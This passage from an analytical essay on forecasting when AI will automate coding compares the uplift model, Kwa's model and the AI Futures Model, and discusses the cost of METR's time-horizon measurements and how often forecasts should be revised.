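where u is the present uplift, U the uplift at which a company has an Automated Coder, and d the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The table changes one input at a time.

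| Change | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The required uplift has little effect on the forecast, though it sounds like the hardest number to guess. Present uplift matters far more, even though someone could in principle measure it today. Both values in the table come from real evidence. METR's study of developers gave 1.04 at the low end, and METR thought its results were biased downward. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4.

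Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the survey figure because a speed-up that large should have made overall AI progress much faster than Anthropic reported.

The word "uplift" also has several meanings. In a May survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) asked about speed separately from value, meaning how useful the respondent's team or managers would find the result. Someone who writes a tool in a tenth of the usual time has gained a lot of speed, but very little value if nobody needed the tool.

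METR's July note on researcher uplift, also by Kwa, shows that coding speed can rise much more than total output. It starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before. If coding and other work are moderately good substitutes, this implies that researchers write code 4.8 times as fast and that their total output rose about 2.9-fold. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers spend less time coding and more on whatever is holding them up. To write eight times as much code in less time, they must code 23 times as fast, but their total output still rises only 2.75-fold.

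The estimate for total output hardly changes, but the one for coding speed, which the three-parameter model requires as an input, varies almost fivefold. With a present uplift of 8, the Automated Coder would be seven months away, and with 23 it would already exist. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is far below both, and lines of code probably exaggerate the gain. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error.

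The doubling time also comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. They implied an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

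The AI Futures Project defends the data by pointing out that if staff overstate the gain by the same proportion every time, the exaggeration cancels and the doubling time is still right. But the first survey's figure was a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second's was a geometric mean. Some of the apparent growth could come from that difference.

A reader of the August post raised the more basic objection that uplift measures how much AI helps human coders, but an Automated Coder has to work without them. A tool could make people 20 times faster and still be useless on its own. The AI Futures Project took its required uplift from the full model, where the median was 32. It lowered this to 20 because the full model doesn't allow for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people. The short model therefore relies on the full model for the link between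 helping coders and replacing them.

It also doesn't estimate how much faster AI progress would be by then. Redwood Research guesses that overall progress would double once AI made researchers' labour about 5 times as fast. Redwood reads the AI Futures Model as requiring about 8 times, and Anthropic's own statement as implying about 40.

### The three models side by side

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Uplift model |
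|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 | 3 |
| Date made | December 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Milestone | Automated Coder, then two later stages | 99% of AI research and development automated | Automated Coder |
| Main inputs | time horizons, computing power, staff, research taste | software progress, present automation, speed of automation | present uplift, its doubling time, required uplift |
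| Result | 2029 with Kokotajlo's values, late 2030 with Lifland's | mid- or late 2032 | May 2028 with Kokotajlo's values |
| Questions it can answer | when AI automates coding, what follows, how limits on computing power change it | when AI does nearly all the research and how much output rises | when AI automates coding and how a new uplift figure changes the date |

The dates aren't directly comparable because automating 99% of all AI research and development is harder than automating coding. The forecasters also made their estimates at different times, and by August the AI Futures Project had already moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder forward once.

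Kwa's model and the uplift model are closely related. In Kwa's model, a company whose AI does a share f of the tasks has an uplift of 1/(1 − f). Uplift minus 1 is then f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated to remaining tasks, which grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. The uplift model also assumes this growth.

The difference of about four years between their dates has three parts. In Kwa's terms, an uplift of 20 means 95% automation and an uplift of 100 means 99%. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 100 moves Kokotajlo's date from May 2028 to May 2029. The middle of Kwa's ranges implies a doubling time of 9.2 months instead of 5, which moves the date to September 2031. Everything else in Kwa's model adds about another year.

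More than half of the difference therefore comes from one input. Some of that may be justified, because AI may be automating coding faster than the rest of research. Kwa also measures uplift as the equivalent of extra workers, which isn't the same as extra speed. Still, someone deciding which date to believe should start with how fast uplift is growing, and can ignore most of the other parameters until that is clearer.

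### Whether agreement is evidence

Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. That was a fair conclusion about the equations, because his much shorter model, which left out time horizons and research taste, gave a date not far from those the longer model was giving at the time. But he based his model on the AI Futures Model and took many of his values from the same small group of forecasters. If those forecasters all overestimate how fast automation will spread, both models' dates will be too early.

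The AI Futures Project's own comparison has a similar weakness. Since August, its full model has estimated the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires in three ways. The first extrapolates time horizons to a required length. The second uses present uplift and its doubling time to fit a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, then finds where the curve reaches full automation. The third extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that the forecasters guess would correspond to an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

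The developers give uplift the most weight because it is clearer which level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder than which time horizon or level of revenue does. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave nearly the same date.

He considered this agreement some reason to be more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the group calculated the dates afterwards. His argument has some force. A time horizon of many years is a strange thing to extrapolate, and if uplift and revenue had pointed to the 2040s, that would have been a warning that the time-horizon method was misleading.

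The three methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute required. They all use the same projections of computing power and staff, which the group had not updated since December, so the agreement between their dates is not evidence that those projections are right. If computing power grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will be too early.

A little statistics shows how much this matters. If each date has a typical error of s and the errors have a correlation of ρ, two of the dates typically differ by

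s × √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose each forecast is typically off by two years. If the errors are independent, two of the forecast dates will typically be 34 months apart, and averaging all three cuts the typical error to 14 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the dates will typically be about eight months apart, but their average will still be off by almost two years. Close agreement can therefore mean that the errors are small or that they are nearly the same, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

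Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods, which makes a high correlation more likely. He had also published a median of mid-2028 in April, and his uplift inputs gave May 2028. His expectations could have influenced those inputs even if he didn't deliberately calculate the result. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, and anyone who works on AI timelines professionally would know roughly what date that gives at five months per doubling.

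The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift values.

The group had similar freedom in forecasting revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected growth to slow and used medians of five- to sevenfold. That may well be right, but the group already had a date in mind when it made this judgement.

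Kokotajlo saw further convergence in the grading of *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028, close to his other dates. This is weak support, because a range of paces gives a range of dates, and one was likely to fit. He moved his forecast only one month earlier in response, which seems about right.

A better test would have different people set the inputs for each method and commit to them before anyone ran the model. This would take little work because the software already exists. The results so far suggest that the dates would spread out. In December, the same model and data gave Kokotajlo and Lifland dates more than a year apart. In August, a reader pointed out that their forecasts for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually everything, had not converged, and Lifland agreed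 that this was somewhat concerning.

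## What it takes to keep a forecast current, and how often to revise it

The AI Futures Model, Kwa's model, the uplift model and a straight-line trend all need new inputs to stay current. Refitting a line through METR's time horizons takes a minute, but producing one more point for it takes METR at least a week or two, not counting the time needed to write the tasks and work out how long people take to do them.

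### What a trend line costs to measure

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed people on the tasks, and METR still does this where it can. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. To test a new AI model, staff connect it to tools, try it on a small set of tasks, and then run about 1,000 attempts, six for each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the attempts should take about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check whether the model cheated. METR can't keep up with every release. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so anyone extending the trend had to do so without those models.

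Long tasks are especially scarce. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer, and METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* had earlier criticized the original suite for having just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the best models' time horizons passed through in 2025.

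Longer tasks take much more work to time. If METR wanted three successful timings of each of 20 tasks, and each task took one working month (about 167 hours), it would need about 10,000 hours of skilled work, or five years for one person, not counting failed attempts.

Timing people is also imprecise. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging three timings would reduce the factor of 3 to about 1.8. A single timing of a 16-hour task takes two days of skilled labour but isn't much more precise than an estimate. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than these errors, since it often leaves a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

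Changing the test tasks changes the measured trend. Moving from the old suite to the January one lengthened GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and shortened that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The set of AI models compared also changed slightly, but most of the difference came from the new tasks. A forecaster who switched to the new suite would have seen faster progress even if no new AI model had come out.

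Errors in the analysis affect everyone who uses the data. METR assumes that the probability of success on a task of length t is

σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic function, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March, METR's code penalised large values of β, which made all the curves too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task. Removing the penalty lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time.

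Some choices that METR considers reasonable have larger effects than that mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours. The same method would have given only 9 hours if the model had done better and passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop of 0.7 doublings, or about three months of progress.

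METR also tested several kinds of curve on tasks held out from the fit. The version with a single β for all AI models predicted best. Giving each model its own β increased variance more than it reduced bias.

The time-horizon scale may have exaggerated some of the growth. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30. The horizons METR measured rose through most of that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They have since grown beyond it, so this effect doesn't explain the recent pace.

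In February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The November update that added longer and more open-ended tasks had eleven named contributors, and people also have to judge the results of open-ended tasks. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, so a larger budget may not bring faster updates.

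The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on dozens of benchmarks, and adding an AI model takes at least four scores. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself, typically 16 times per model on two of them, and uses outside scores for others because running them would be too expensive. Outside scores aren't always comparable with Epoch AI's. On one science benchmark, Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%.

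Epoch AI, which maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff (Epoch AI, 2026). That money also paid for reports, a newsletter, and databases of chips and data centres, so the index accounts for only part of it. Eli Lifland used ECI to set the recent rate of software progress in the AI Futures Model. He didn't have to pay for the index, which is funded mostly by philanthropic grants and donations.

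Benchmarks need repairs too. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, had 50 research-level problems from a team that included university professors. A panel of leading mathematicians had tested and approved most of them, but in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, leaving 43 in the hardest tier. By September Epoch AI considered that tier saturated, so the corrected version was useful for tracking the best models for about three months.

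### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project's record shows what upkeep involves for forecasters who get their data free. In April 2026 the project tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. The table shows what happened, using dates from the project's blog and the November post.

| Revision | Days since the last one | Reason | Effect on forecast dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 92 | planned | about 1.5 years earlier |
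| 16 August | 136 | planned, but late | slightly earlier |
| 10 November | 86 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | automated AI researcher now likely in 2027 |

The April revision had several causes. The group switched to METR's January suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months. The change in doubling time probably mattered most. Kokotajlo's old requirement was about 12 doublings away, so with a constant doubling time, taking 1.5 months off each doubling would bring the date forward by 18 months. The group partly attributed the faster doubling time to METR's new suite, so some of the revision reflected a change in measurement rather than in AI.

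The group called its August post the "Q2.5" update. Two publications delayed it, *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July and proposals for US regulation on 5 August. The group added the uplift and revenue methods in this update. It also adjusted its estimates of research taste after seeing unpublished results from another organisation.

Brendan Halstead wrote that he now expected more investment in AI than he had in December, when the group last updated its series for computing power and staff. The old inputs therefore probably made the forecast dates somewhat too late. The group may have had good reasons, but it had spent months adding structure and had not done the apparently easier job of updating these inputs.

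One repair corrected an assumption made to save effort and had nothing to do with new data. The code had left out any speedup of today's research from AI, and the AI Futures Project found that this was becoming inaccurate.

Suppose that time horizons double three times a year and that effective compute would grow tenfold a year without AI's help. The old code would count a tenfold increase as three doublings. But if AI's help has already raised growth to 16-fold a year, which is 1.2 factors of ten, a tenfold increase is worth only 2.5 doublings. The old code would then apply three doublings per tenfold increase to the faster growth and project 3.6 doublings a year instead of three. This error makes the forecast date for the Automated Coder too early.

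The approximation was reasonable when the developers chose it, but it failed because AI progressed. Adding recent data points would not have corrected it. A model with more parts has more assumptions that can become outdated this way, and someone has to remember they are there.

The November revision was much faster. METR had published its assessment of Anthropic earlier that month, and Lifland and colleagues responded by the 10th. They left the AI Futures Model and its parameter ranges unchanged, and discarded the simulations that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up they had derived from METR's result. In the remaining simulations, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median date was later because this implied slower growth.

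Filtering takes far less time than re-estimating 33 parameters, but it relies on the least tested part of the model. Fewer than 4% of the simulations in Kokotajlo's August version reached that speed-up, and those combine values he had thought unlikely. If the model missed the acceleration because it leaves out one of the causes, the simulations that happened to match it may soon become inaccurate. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

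They also ran several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in research taste gave a date of July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. The simple methods were therefore enough to move the forecast, and the filtered model gave a more extreme date than any of them.

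### A rule for the interval

Suppose each revision costs c hours. Measure the harm from an out-of-date forecast in hours too, by dividing the loss by the value of an hour. Right after a revision this harm is zero, and it then grows steadily, so that after t quarters the forecast is losing kt hours per quarter. Over an interval of T quarters the losses add up to kT²/2. The average cost per quarter is

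c/T + kT/2

The first term falls as revisions become rarer and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + k/2, to zero gives the best interval and the lowest cost:

T = √(2c/k), cost = √(2ck)

Companies use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

With c = 60 and k = 30, the best interval between revisions is two quarters. The team then spends an average of 30 hours per quarter on revisions and loses the equivalent of another 30 to staleness, for a total of 60. For a simpler model that goes stale equally fast but takes only 15 hours to revise, the best interval is one quarter and the total is 30 hours per quarter. The simpler model is better if its extra structural error adds a loss equivalent to less than 30 hours per quarter.

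Most of that saving comes from making each revision quicker rather than revising more often. If the team revised the simpler model only every two quarters, it would spend 7.5 hours on revisions and lose 30 to staleness, for a total of 37.5. Revising every quarter would save only another 7.5 hours.

The simpler model's advantage shrinks if the team also has to do the measurement. Suppose each revision of either model needs 80 hours of new measurements. A revision then takes 95 hours for the simpler model and 140 for the other, and the totals per quarter are about 75 and 92 hours. The simpler model's advantage falls from 30 hours to 16. Drawing a straight line through METR's data takes a forecaster very little time, but a funder who also pays for the data spends much more.

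Nobody knows k precisely, but a rough guess is enough. Revising at r times the best interval multiplies the total cost by

(r + 1/r)/2

A team that waits twice or half as long as it should between revisions raises its cost by 25%, but it would have to misjudge k by a factor of four to be that far off. If a quarter was the right interval for the AI Futures Project, waiting a quarter and a half, until August, raised its cost by about 8%.

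The assumption that harm grows steadily fits a quantity that drifts at random, because its expected squared error grows in proportion to time. If the forecaster has the pace of progress wrong, the squared error grows with the square of time. For a loss rate of at², the best interval between revisions is the cube root of 3c/(2a). This interval depends less on the effort of revising than it does when harm grows steadily. A model that takes four times as long to revise should have an interval about 1.6 times as long, instead of twice as long.

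The formula also assumes that people use the forecast all the time. If a government sets its budget once a year, one revision shortly before that decision is more useful than three spread over the year.

### What refitting gains

Marco Zanotti's tests on shop sales, which compared single models with averages, also varied how often the program refitted each model. Refitting less often substantially reduced the computation needed and had little effect on the accuracy of point forecasts. The sales records were already long, so a few more weeks of data added little information, whereas each new data point matters more in a short series on AI progress.

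The ten quarterly measurements used earlier to compare a line with a quadratic give a rough idea of how much refitting helps. The line's typical error for a date four quarters ahead was 0.49 doublings. Refitting it with one more measurement lowers the error for that date to 0.41, and a second lowers it to 0.35. At a doubling time of four months, the first refit reduces the error by about ten days, so a forecaster who skips it loses very little accuracy if the trend hasn't changed.

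New data can make a forecaster less certain. When a reader asked whether a year of new data should narrow its range of dates for the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the range could easily grow. If progress looks slow, more of the probability moves into later years, and the dates spread out because computing power and staff are expected to grow more slowly then.

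Refitting also can't correct a measure that no longer tracks what the forecast is meant to predict. Naam argues that the gap between METR's trend and AI's performance on real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. If he is right, a forecaster who promptly adds every new METR result will have a current forecast of the wrong quantity. His own series covers only a few months and depends on what companies choose to release, so it can't yet replace METR's.

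### Waiting for the calendar or for news

The largest and smallest of the three revisions in 2026 don't fit well with the idea that a forecast goes out of date at a steady rate. The smallest came in August, after the longest gap. News about AI arrives unevenly, through major model releases and occasional reports like METR's, so a team might do better to revise when such news comes out.

Suppose a sudden change occurs once a year on average, and a forecast that doesn't account for it leads to a loss of 120 hours per quarter until someone revises it. With an average of 0.25 changes per quarter, k is 0.25 × 120 = 30, the same as before. If each revision takes 60 hours, revising every two quarters still brings the total to 60 hours per quarter, 30 for revisions and 30 lost to the outdated forecast. A team that spots each change immediately and revises only then spends an average of 15 hours per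 quarter on revisions. Even with 10 hours of monitoring per quarter, its total is 25 hours.

This advantage depends on spotting changes quickly. If the team notices each change a quarter late, it loses another 30 hours per quarter, for a total of 55. If it also has one false alarm every two quarters, the total rises to 85, and revising on a fixed schedule would have lost fewer hours. Both problems are realistic, since the method that Ho and colleagues tested took months to detect a real acceleration and often reported false ones.

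Revising in response to one surprising result can also mean chasing noise. If a forecast and a new measurement both have errors that are roughly normal on a log scale, the best estimate moves from the forecast towards the measurement by the fraction

s²/(s² + m²)

where s is the uncertainty of the forecast and m that of the measurement. Suppose a forecaster in August expected AI to be speeding up progress 1.2-fold by November, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. That makes s about 0.2. METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace, from 1.3 to 3, makes m about 0.25 if the range covers 90% of the probability and the share due to AI is equally uncertain. The fraction is then 0.38, and the new estimate is about 1.4. Keeping only simulations that match 1.7 treats the measurement as exact.

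However, a forecaster who has just been badly surprised should also doubt the old range. If s was really 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.71 and the estimate to about 1.5. The right size of revision depends on how much the forecaster trusted the model beforehand, and METR's report alone can't determine that. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence for shorter timelines, though they called the report the biggest single source.

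thezvi, who considers many of the November revisions months overdue, also worries that some people are overreacting. These complaints are compatible. A forecaster who ignores small pieces of evidence until a striking one arrives will be late, and may then give that one piece too much weight. Regular small revisions reduce the first problem, which is an argument for the calendar even when most quarters bring little news.

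A team can run quick checks on a schedule and rebuild the model only when a check fails. Comparing *AI 2027* with events works well as a check. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a preliminary update to their grading in July, without waiting for the August revision of the model.

To limit false alarms, the team should decide in advance what counts as a failed check. It could rebuild the model whenever a measure falls in a range that the current forecast gave less than a 5% chance. With ten independent measures, though, at least one would trigger a rebuild about 40% of the time even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated. Keeping the overall false-alarm risk near 5% would require a threshold of about 0.5% for each measure. Few forecasters can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so a team is probably better off watching two or three measures than ten.
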